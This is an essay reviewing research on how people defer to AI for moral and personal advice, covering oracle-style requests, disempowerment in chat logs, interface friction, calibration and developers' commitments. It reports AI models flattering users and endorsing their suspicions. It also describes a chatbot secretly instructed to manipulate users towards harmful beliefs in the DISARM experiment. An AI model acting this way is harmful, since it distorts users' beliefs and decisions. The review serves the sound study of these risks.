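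Hills and her critics don't seem very far apart. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people moral knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on reliable testimony or better to ignore it. Hills says that trusting moral testimony is rarely ideal but not always unacceptable.

The main question for someone using an AI is whether she has as good a reason to trust it as Peter has to trust the women. He can see that they notice things he misses, and they have first-hand experience of what they describe. The resident might know from experience that she judges poorly when angry, which is a reason to ask somebody, but not yet a reason to ask a model that has only her version of the quarrel.

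### Taking advice without deferring

Hills does not object to advice. In her view, a good person will often talk through a moral problem with others, because weighing what they say is a way of using moral understanding.

Advice differs from deference in why the person keeps the belief afterwards. Suppose the model tells the resident that she owes her friend an apology because she repeated something the friend had told her in confidence. If she sees why that was a betrayal, she has her own reason to apologise, and would still think she should if the model later gave a different answer. If she would drop the belief once the model's answer changed, she was deferring. So somebody can follow moral advice autonomously even if she would never have thought of the reason herself.

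Models are well suited to giving this kind of advice because they can explain their verdicts and answer questions about them. But a person can be given reasons and still not base their judgement on them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigated whether people change their moral judgements because of a model's reasons or because they defer to it. The answer seems to be a mixture of the two, as its title suggests. In one of its studies, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models, but the models persuaded them just as much about everyday dilemmas.

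*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that people may listen to moral arguments from a model because they don't think it has motives of its own. This could help the resident if she gets defensive when her sister criticises her. It could also make her less careful, since a model can serve its developer's or operator's aims without having any motives.

### Asking for verdicts

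In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues get around the lack of right answers by studying how people ask their questions. By oracle use, they mean asking a model to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or words on a personal matter. The alternative is to ask for material that helps a person produce her own. They divide such requests into four pairs:

| What the person is doing | Asking for a verdict or finished text | Asking for material or help |
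|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are some ways to read this text? |
| Making a judgement | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to criticise me? | Deliberator: what might affect whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: what should my fitness goals be? | Strategist: how could I go about setting fitness goals? |
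| Writing something | Ghost-writer: write a text telling her I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer but still firm |

They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort people's messages into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else. Two trained people labelled a sample of 219 messages and chose the same category as the model more than 70% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

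They first applied this to about 68,000 messages from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace comes from 1,058 people who used a range of models in 2026. When people in either collection asked a personal question about what to believe, such as what a friend meant or who was in the wrong, they asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time. Requests about actions were more evenly divided. People asked the model to decide in about 45% of questions about what to do, and to write the text from scratch in a little over half of writing requests.

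The 90% figure may partly reflect how people normally talk. People also ask their friends "Was I unfair?", and hardly anybody asks a friend to list the considerations that bear on fairness. The person asking may then argue with the answer or ignore it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people phrase questions, not what they do with the replies.

### A change over time that people didn't notice

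Conversations in public collections may not be typical of private ones, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that let people upload their own chat histories. Fifty-two Americans donated data on 140,834 messages, dated from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of messages that asked for a verdict or a finished text rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time.

The increase was uneven. In the last two years of the data, the odds that a message asked the model for a decision rose by 35% a year in messages about work, but showed no clear trend in messages about relationships. Requests for a judgement, such as who was in the wrong, increased in both. Requests for the model to write something from scratch fell in both, and the odds fell by 59% a year in messages about relationships.

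It's hard to know how far this applies to other people. Participants had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified finished the study. The models also changed a lot over those years, so some of the increase may be a response to better answers. In WildChat, requests to interpret and requests to judge both increased as a share of personal messages, but only the increase in requests to interpret is still statistically significant as a share of all messages.

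Before uploading their histories, participants ranked how often they used AI in each role. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, although random guessing among the eight roles would have got six or seven right. Asking the model to decide was the most common role, but participants as a group ranked it fourth. They ranked asking for information to help them make a judgement second, when it was second from last.

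When the 52 participants saw the results, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they wanted to use AI less as an oracle. One said that asking AI to decide was a habit in stressful periods, which faded when life returned to normal. But 25 said they were using AI about as much as they wanted to, while 23 said they used it too much. The report may have influenced these reactions by labelling oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", since most people would rather see themselves in the second description.

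### Why people ask a model to decide

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether people ask for more verdicts when they think they are talking to an AI. They had 520 Americans discuss a personal decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with somebody they believed was another participant. The supposed human was also an AI told to imitate a person, and it replied after realistic delays. Requests for a verdict or a finished text made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human.

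These figures don't show that people arrive expecting a machine to decide for them. In their first messages, before any reply, 29.7% of people talking to the AI and 26.4% of those talking to the supposed human made such a request, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap emerged during the conversation, perhaps because people were responding to the ordinary AI's style, which was probably more like an adviser's than that of the AI imitating a participant. On average, people in both groups changed their decisions by about the same amount. But those who had asked for at least one verdict or finished text changed theirs about 30% more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they were more open to influence from the start.

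In logs from the three-week study, in which people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, the researchers found more evidence that a model's behaviour matters. Requests for a verdict or a finished text made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The 1,015 people in this analysis sent an average of 94 messages each, so people with the sycophantic or challenging assistant made about one more such request over the three weeks than people with the neutral one.

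The kind of request also differed. People using the sycophantic assistant increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people using the challenging one increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. An assistant that takes sides seems to prompt people to ask which side is right. If so, developers could reduce these requests by changing how models reply, which Cheng and colleagues have also tried.

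### Conversations that could leave people worse off

Asking for a verdict does no harm if the person gets good advice and thinks about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might do harm. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

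They illustrate these three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might not change his factual beliefs but pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or he might understand the facts and know what he values, but ask the assistant to write his public comment because he is short of time, and the comment might misstate his position.

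Claude models rated the conversations on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Severe potential for distorting beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

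In summaries of the conversations, some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the model called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. Others asked for romantic messages word for word, and the model wrote them and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs most often concerned what another person thought or felt, and the model more often endorsed the user's suspicions than made something up. The resident's question about her friend is of this kind.

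The ratings are fairly rough. In a comparison with human labels, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. That isn't a very demanding test on a four-level scale, since rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones.

### From potential to actual harm

These figures measure what could go wrong. To find cases where something had gone wrong, Sharma and colleagues looked for users who said they regretted taking the advice or who had acted on a false belief. They found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages written by the model and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

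The researchers think these figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret following advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. That seems likely, but classifier errors could also inflate the figures. The 0.018% is about 270 conversations, and if the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, about 150 of those 270 would be mistakes.

They found no actual distortion of values in that week's conversations, but their method would have had trouble detecting it, because a person whose values have changed usually judges the change by her new values and so has no reason to express regret.

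User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. But it stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer who relied on these ratings would therefore learn about advice that users regretted following but miss the false beliefs.

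The higher approval doesn't necessarily mean people like having their judgement distorted. Users with a painful problem may be grateful for any help, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also suggest people may have a strong desire to defer.

### When a change in values is one's own

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make good decisions, and authenticity, which requires a person's values to be her own. They think authentic values can change, and propose only that a person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

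Buijsman and colleagues worry that people won't notice how using AI changes them. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant. Only 10% of participants noticed its bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues also cite a study by Vicente and Matute, in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and later kept making the same kind of mistake without its help. Neither experiment tested people's values, meaning what they care about most, so the idea that small shifts add up to a change in values is still a prediction.

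Requiring people to be aware of every influence also seems too strict. Most people got many of their values from parents, friends and novels without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues require only that someone could notice the influence in principle. But then it matters a lot how hard noticing would be, and a slant that an assistant repeats over hundreds of private conversations may be harder to notice than a mother's opinions about money.

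A person's authentic values can also be bad. If the resident wants to humiliate her friend, a model that helps her may be respecting her values, while one that urges her to calm down may be imposing its own. Sharma and colleagues say that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering the user, though they left out users who showed malicious intent. Their view seems right when she is deciding whether to take a job that pays less, because the answer depends mostly on what she cares about. It seems less right when she asks whether she was unfair to her friend, because her own values don't settle that question when the friend's interests count too.

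### Losing a skill and losing control

People who often ask a model what to do may get worse at deciding for themselves. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't always disempowering, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. In their view, a lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Buijsman and colleagues similarly think it may not matter if a programmer gets worse at coding alone, so long as she produces better code with an AI than she used to without one.

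The claim is surely true of navigation, but that is an easy case. The driver chooses the destination, she can see whether she has arrived, and a wrong turn usually delays her by a few minutes. None of this holds if she asks a model whether to end a friendship. The model is then helping her decide what to aim for, and she may never find out that she chose wrongly.

Some tasks combine both kinds of skill. If the resident has a model write all her apologies, she may get worse at phrasing them tactfully, which is no great loss. But when she decides what to say, she also works out what she did wrong and whether she is sorry. If she stops doing that, she loses something she needs to act on her values, even if her friends receive better letters.

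The definition also has a gap, because Sharma and colleagues say that disempowerment concerns outcomes and not capacities. A woman might no longer be able to make any personal decision alone, but have a model whose advice always matches her own values. By that standard she isn't disempowered, because her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. Yet this depends on a company that could change the model next week. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and colleagues say that what matters is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond", which fits this case better.

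Losing a skill can be harmless, but probably not when the skill is judging what to do with one's life. It is unknown whether people lose that skill by using AI, or how quickly. Buijsman and colleagues think lost competence is easier to repair than changed values, and that taking the AI away may sometimes be enough.

### Choosing to defer

Someone might object that this worry is patronising. Adults often hand decisions to others, as when they let a financial adviser pick their pension fund, follow a religious teacher, or leave every holiday to a husband who enjoys planning. If the resident decides to let a model choose for her, that decision is hers, and overruling it in the name of autonomy looks self-defeating. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't a problem in itself and that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority, but they see more potential for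 harm when people do so without informed consent.

The view is right about many decisions. A person who is exhausted by choices and lets a model plan her meals has given up very little. People can even use a model's verdict to find out what they want. Cheng and colleagues describe research on coin tosses in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they had already preferred. If the model tells the resident to stay in her job and she is disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants, provided she pays attention to the feeling and doesn't just obey.

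But respecting a person's choice requires that she made one, and many people who defer to a model don't seem to have done so. Most of the 52 people who donated their histories didn't know which role they used most. Someone might ask for help with one awkward text, then another, and a year later ask what to say to everyone she knows, without ever deciding to rely on a model in her friendships. The argument from choice is stronger for the 25 people who said they were using AI about as much as they wanted, because they had at least seen their own figures first.

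A person who defers to an AI needs a reason to choose that adviser and a way to stop deferring to it. People usually know something about the financial adviser who manages their pension or the husband who plans their holidays, and they can see over the years how things turn out. But a developer may replace the AI model a person decided to trust, and that decision doesn't obviously extend to the new model.

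The argument for deferring to an AI model is weakest when a user asks it what to value. She can sensibly let it choose a route, a recipe or even a job if she can still tell whether the choice suits her, which requires some values of her own. If she takes her values from the model too, she can no longer tell whether it is serving her, and so has no way to decide whether to keep deferring to it.

She also cannot hand the model her responsibility to other people. If she ends a friendship on its advice, her friend can fairly say that she, not the model, owes him an explanation.

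## Safeguards in models and interfaces

Developers can try to protect people from over-reliance and steering by changing how a model answers or what an app asks people to do before they accept an answer. These changes usually take extra time or make the product less popular. Most experiments on them lasted a single session.

### Answering before the AI does

Friction is a step added to an interface to make people think before accepting an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether these steps also stop people from following an AI's mistakes.

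They showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. One group worked alone. The others had help from a simulated AI, whose suggestions were sometimes wrong, in one of five designs:

| Design | When the person saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons |
|---|---|
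| Explanation | Immediately |
| Uncertainty | Immediately, with a confidence figure if the AI was unsure |
| On demand | Only if she clicked a button |
| Update | After making her own choice, which she could then change |
| Wait | After 30 seconds |

Together, the three forcing functions (the on-demand, update and wait designs) reduced over-reliance compared with the two designs that showed everything immediately. People still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

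Buçinca and colleagues think that people seldom study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of its competence, which improves just because an explanation is there. Someone who has already chosen an answer has more reason to read the explanation when the AI disagrees with her. If the resident writes down how she expects the congestion charge to affect the queues, and the assistant then predicts something else, she will probably want to know why.

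On average, the forcing functions helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. Friction may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept whatever the AI suggests.

The meal task also had a clear moment of decision, which a conversation often lacks. Ibrahim and colleagues point out in their paper on over-reliance that people come to rely on a language model over many turns, as it shapes their wording and ideas as well as their conclusions. An app that makes the resident pause before the model's final verdict may intervene too late if her whole understanding of the issue came from the model's first reply.

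### Friction with language models

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested friction on AI-assisted writing. Their system planned the steps it would take and wrote a draft, which participants reviewed to decide whether it was ready to use. Before the review, one group had to answer short questions about what the plan took for granted, and a second had to answer questions about how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group answered both sets and a fourth answered none.

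Among the 214 participants, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking both sets seemed no better and possibly worse. Yet participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that chose its questions by asking users which they liked would have picked the less effective set.

The resident could ask the same question of an answer about the charge. If the assistant predicts shorter queues, she might notice that the prediction assumes drivers can switch to a bus.

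Friction can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models when making decisions, cites research in which forcing functions may have made people more inclined to accept a machine's answer. It also mentions "alert fatigue," in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

As models improve, friction takes more of the user's time for each mistake it helps catch. Suppose an app makes the resident wait 30 seconds for each of 100 answers, or 50 minutes in total. If 20 of the answers are wrong and the pauses help her catch 8 of them, she spends about 6 minutes per mistake caught. If only 2 are wrong and the pauses work equally well, she catches fewer than one on average and spends more than an hour per mistake caught. A pause on every answer soon stops being worthwhile. It makes more sense to use friction only for questions where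 a mistake would matter, such as how to vote, and not for questions about bus times.

Whoever controls the friction can also misuse it. If the council's assistant showed the case for the charge immediately but made residents click twice and wait for the case against it, fewer would read the case against it.

### Saying how sure the model is

If a model marked its doubtful answers, people could check those and skip the rest. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and marks 40 as doubtful, including 17 of the 20 wrong ones. The resident can then find most of the mistakes by checking fewer than half of the answers. But if the marks are no better than random, the 40 doubtful answers will contain only about 8 mistakes, and the other 12 or so will be among the answers she has been told she can trust.

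The marks therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues report that this is harder to achieve with language models than with older systems that predicted a single label. Training can make calibration worse, because human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, correct or not. Developers who want a model to say "I'm not sure" may have to stop penalising that answer during training.

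Showing a confidence figure may have little effect by itself. In the meal experiment, the design that showed one was one of two that did worse than the forcing functions. Confidence figures also suit some questions better than others. A model can be 70% confident that the charge will shorten the queues, but it is unclear what it would mean to be 70% confident that £5 a day is fair.

Stated uncertainty doesn't protect people from steering either. An assistant could mention every weakness in the shopkeepers' figures and none in the council's. Even if each doubt were justified, the resident would come away too confident in the charge.

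### Showing sources and the other side

Links to sources mainly protect against invented facts. If the assistant cites a traffic study, the resident can check whether the study exists and what it found. Earlier research suggests that sources make people rely less on wrong answers. But people have to open the links. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers record how often they do, since someone who relies heavily on a model and rarely checks it may be relying on it too much.

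A link may also lead to something another model wrote. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. If that rate applied to the articles an assistant links to, someone who opened five would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one that AI had helped to write. Such an article may be accurate, but it is weaker as an independent check. Marchal and colleagues propose technical provenance systems, which would record where information came from. Neither links nor provenance records would show the resident which studies the assistant left out.

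Opposing arguments could fill that gap. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against each answer, though the groups were small. But models can argue well for either side, so readers can't judge which side is right by how well a model argues for it. In the *Who Does What?* experiments, models gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words.

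Two cases of equal length can also make a lopsided question look balanced. An assistant would do better to give the strongest evidence on each side and say where most of the evidence points, though the resident would then be relying on its judgement again. Some systems that Ibrahim and colleagues describe explain the alternatives only when the AI's confidence is low. This saves the reader time but works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

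### Labelling manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that labels manipulative replies. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

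About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted them after the model's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

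People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, and people with DISARM moved 3.3, so the labels removed 78% of the effect. People with DISARM also thought the advice was more biased and trusted the model's intentions less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, whichever way they had moved.

This is a large effect, but DISARM had information that a real product would lack. Before each reply, the model wrote a plan stating its tactic and aim, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. The researchers also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with agreement between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

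Even a much better detector could raise many false alarms, because most replies in ordinary use are presumably not manipulative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. That adds 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its 65 warnings would be right. People might start to ignore the warnings, or stop believing good advice.

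The experiment can't show how likely this is, because nobody used DISARM with an honest assistant. People may have become better at recognising manipulation, or they may have discounted everything from a chatbot that a notice had labelled manipulative. Discounting everything was right in this experiment but would be a mistake with a good tutor. Everyone in the DISARM group got the notice, the tags and the summary together, so it isn't clear which of them worked.

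The hidden aim may have been the most useful thing to disclose. If the app told the resident that the council wanted her vote, she would know to look for what the assistant left out, even if none of its replies had a tag. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's influence by showing people its instructions, without using a detector. An operator could disclose an aim it had given the assistant, but not a bias that nobody knew about.

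People who see a warning must also decide what to do next. About 40% of the messages people sent while using DISARM showed no resistance, and under 5% challenged the model's motives. Smith and colleagues worry that labels could become a "protective honeypot" that makes it seem safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant. They suggest the app should sometimes help people leave. They also cite older research which found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

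### Assistants that ask questions

A more ambitious approach is for the assistant to ask questions and give hints instead of answers. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT and Google's Guided Learning for Gemini, both introduced in 2025, work roughly this way. A student who asks for the solution to an equation might first have to say what she would do to both sides. These modes make students practice, and a lack of practice seems to be why people do worse alone after copying a model's answers.

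The evidence for these study modes is mostly indirect. In earlier trials, tutors that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot, and some purpose-built tutors taught people well. The results for Khanmigo, a product with a similar aim, were less encouraging because pupils rarely used it. Study modes may have the same problem, since a student who wants to finish her homework can switch back to ordinary chat and ask for the answer.

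Some designs make students reason through a problem before they get an answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe a system by Kazemitabaar and others that asked beginners to explain their reasoning step by step before it gave them code. This kept them engaged and discouraged copying. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader design, a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that supports a person's inquiry without claiming any authority over what is true. The paper argues that models can suggest hypotheses but can't take responsibility for them or reflect on whether to give them up. No trial has yet shown that people learn more from such a partner.

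Responding with a question works much better in some subjects than in others. A student can often work out the next step of an equation from what she already knows. But if the resident asks how many cars use the main road at eight in the morning, replying "What do you think?" wastes her time, because she can't work out the number herself.

Questions can steer people too. An assistant might ask the resident how she would feel if her children breathed less exhaust, then whether shorter queues would help ambulances, and never ask about the cleaner whose shift starts before the first bus. The resident would supply every answer herself, and might be more confident in the conclusion because it felt like her own. An assistant therefore has to choose its questions as fairly as an honest adviser chooses evidence.

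### Warning signs and limits on the AI's role

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems are hard to use well because they give few signs that they are failing. Someone who picks up a broken shovel can see the damage, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. But an AI usually looks the same whether it is working or not, so its user can't tell when to stop relying on it and start checking.

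They propose building in "defeaters", a term from philosophy for information that gives someone a reason to doubt a conclusion. Some defeaters cast doubt on the system's reliability. For example, an AI could warn its user when a case is very different from its training data, because AI systems are generally less reliable on unusual cases. Methods for detecting them already exist.

Other defeaters support a different conclusion. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. It uses all the patient's prescriptions, which can include painkillers for a pet. If a second system flagged prescriptions from a vet, the doctor could see that there might be an innocent explanation. For the resident, a useful defeater might be a note that the council changed its plan last week, after the assistant's information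 was collected.

Defeaters give people a reason to doubt a particular answer, so they are more specific than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. They also take more work, because someone has to anticipate how the system will fail. That is feasible for a tool that does one job but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any topic. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on whether defeaters help people is still lacking.

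They would also limit the jobs that AI does. In their view, people do badly when their main job is to correct an AI's work, because the mistakes are rare and hard to spot and the people checking for them get little practice at the task itself. They cite a study of consultants in which the quality of problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft. By contrast, drivers who get gentle cues through the pedal and steering wheel still have to drive, and their reactions don't slow down.

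Their best example is a Swedish study of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists usually examine each scan. The researchers replaced one of them with an AI that worked separately, and either could flag a scan for follow-up. This saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. Working separately matters because each reader can catch cancers the other misses. If the radiologist and the AI each detect 80% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it, they still miss 20%. Two separate readers can also raise more false alarms, because either can flag a scan.

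The resident could apply this to the charge by writing down her own reasons before asking for the model's, then comparing the two lists. The update design in the meal experiment used the same step.

Warning users that an AI could be wrong does little good unless they can also disagree with it without being punished. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than the NarxCare system advises can be labelled overprescribers and may risk their licences.

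To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction" that prompts people to reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. The second recommendation seems risky. An assistant that adapts to what a user already cares about is less likely to impose its developer's values, but it could easily become sycophantic. Buijsman and colleagues warn that personalisation needs care, though mainly because of privacy and bias.

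### Teaching a model to give fewer verdicts

Cheng and colleagues found in *LLMs as Oracles* that a model's behaviour affects how often people ask it for verdicts, and then tried to make models give fewer of them. They called a reply "oracular" if it gave the user a verdict or finished text. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, a reply that tells her to do it is oracular even if it gives evidence. A non-oracular reply might describe what PhD programmes involve or help her think about what she wants.

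Their simpler method was to add a description of the user's goal to her message. Saying that she wanted to work the matter out herself consistently made the models' replies less oracular. Saying that she wanted to learn helped slightly, and saying that she wanted a fast answer made the replies more oracular. The effects were in the expected direction for three commercial models, including GPT-5.5, and four small models that anyone can download.

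Results were worse when the models had to infer the user's goal. The commercial models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the small ones. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals made no significant difference, so instructions apparently have to be quite specific about what the user wants.

The other method, direct preference optimisation, changes the model itself by training it on pairs of replies to the same message, one marked as better than the other. Cheng and colleagues took 6,821 messages that had received oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular alternative to each reply. This training made the four small models less oracular by about as much as the added goal had.

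Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the main judge of whether replies were oracular, so the trained models may partly have learned to write in a way that Gemini recognises. However, its judgements agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. A bigger limitation is that nobody used the trained models in conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would think more for themselves.

A reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply, also gave the less oracular replies lower scores for quality. The models that became least oracular scored lowest. They tended to ask more clarifying questions, which the reward model may rate as unhelpful. But retraining can also make a small model less capable, so the lower scores may partly reflect worse answers.

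### Which question raters answer

Cheng and colleagues then asked 198 people to choose between the original replies and the less oracular ones. People who picked the reply they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation.

Both results are close to an even split. The second is also on the edge of statistical significance, and the test seems to treat each person's ten choices as if ten different people had made them. So it would be an exaggeration to say that people love verdicts, or that they reject them once they think about their long-term interests.

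Even so, the simplified formula for how ratings reward agreement suggests that training could magnify these small preferences. Suppose a model gives verdicts half the time, and a developer trains it on choices like those of the first group, who picked the verdict 54% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of a verdict are multiplied by

(0.54 / 0.46)^(1/0.1) ≈ 5,

so the model ends up giving verdicts 83% of the time. If the developer uses the second group's choices instead, the odds are multiplied by

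(0.47 / 0.53)^(1/0.1) ≈ 0.3,

and the model gives verdicts only 23% of the time. Real training wouldn't produce such neat figures, but similar people reading the same kinds of reply could produce two very different assistants, depending on what the developer asked them.

This makes ordinary approval ratings a poor guide to whether an assistant supports independent thinking. Users who give a reply a thumbs-up are answering something like the first group's question. To answer the second group's question, a developer could ask people a week later whether they can explain their decision, or test whether they can handle a similar problem alone. Both would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-ups, and the assistant that did best on these measures might be less popular.

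Companies may already be moving in the wrong direction. When Cheng and colleagues compared models on the same messages, the larger commercial models were generally more oracular than the small ones, and GPT-5.5 was the most oracular. They suspect a feedback loop in which developers optimise for immediate helpfulness, models give more verdicts, users get used to asking for verdicts, and users' ratings shape the next model.

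### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they want their models to treat people's beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and makes objectivity the default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the company wants Claude to help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights". It accepts people's reliance on Claude as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

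These commitments are useful because critics can hold the companies to them, but the documents don't show that the models comply. The results so far are mixed. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, which fits OpenAI's aims. But GPT-5.4-mini sometimes told each side of a quarrel that it wasn't in the wrong, which is hard to reconcile with objectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, which seems inconsistent with the aim of helping people be saner by their own lights.

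These experiments were not designed to test compliance with either document, and some of the results are open to interpretation. GPT-5.5 gives many verdicts, but giving an opinion when asked isn't the same as having an agenda. The phrase "an agenda of its own" also doesn't clearly cover an agenda that belongs to the council.

A promise of objectivity is probably easier to check than a promise to make people better thinkers. An outside tester could measure whether a model's advice changes with the evidence, both with and without an operator's instructions. Testing whether people become better thinkers would mean following users for months and comparing them with people who used a different version of the model or didn't use it.

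### The objection that this is paternalistic

An adult who asks an assistant whether to take a job wants an answer. If the assistant replies with questions about her values, that response assumes she ought to think harder, although she didn't ask for help with that. She may already have thought about it for weeks, or she may be tired, busy, or reasonably prefer to spend her effort on something else. A developer who withholds the answer to protect her autonomy seems to show little respect for it.

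This objection applies to delays and withheld answers, but much less to the other safeguards. When an assistant expresses uncertainty, links to its sources or discloses that the council has told it to win votes, the resident gets more information and remains free to ignore it.

Defenders of friction can also reply that every assistant already makes assumptions about what people want. The commercial models in *LLMs as Oracles* guessed about half the time that the user wanted a fast answer, though nobody had asked her. But even though a developer must choose some default, it still has to justify making people wait or answer questions.

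One such reason might be that people want to think for themselves, even if they don't always act that way. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories what they gained from using AI for personal matters, 83% chose new perspectives or possibilities, and 77% chose a clearer understanding of the situation. But 81% said they turned to AI because it was available when they needed it, and 65% because it was quicker or easier than asking a person. Making the assistant slower would take away part of what they value. Most of these people had misjudged how they used AI, so their stated reasons may not be very reliable.

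The most respectful solution is probably to let people choose. The assistant could ask the resident once whether she would like its opinion or help forming her own, remember her answer for similar questions, and give her the opinion if she changed her mind. This wouldn't help someone who always asks for opinions out of habit, but if the company refused to give them, that person could switch to a competitor with no safeguards. Children are different, since a teacher can reasonably turn off the answers for a ten-year-old learning fractions.

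Sometimes an assistant is wrong to withhold a verdict. Suppose a woman describes a partner who takes her wages, reads her messages and won't let her see her sister, and asks whether this is normal. The assistant has heard only her side and should say so. But if it replies only with questions about how she might interpret his behaviour, it leaves her to rely on her own judgement, which he may have spent years teaching her to doubt. A good friend would tell her that it isn't normal, explain why, and help her find someone to talk to.

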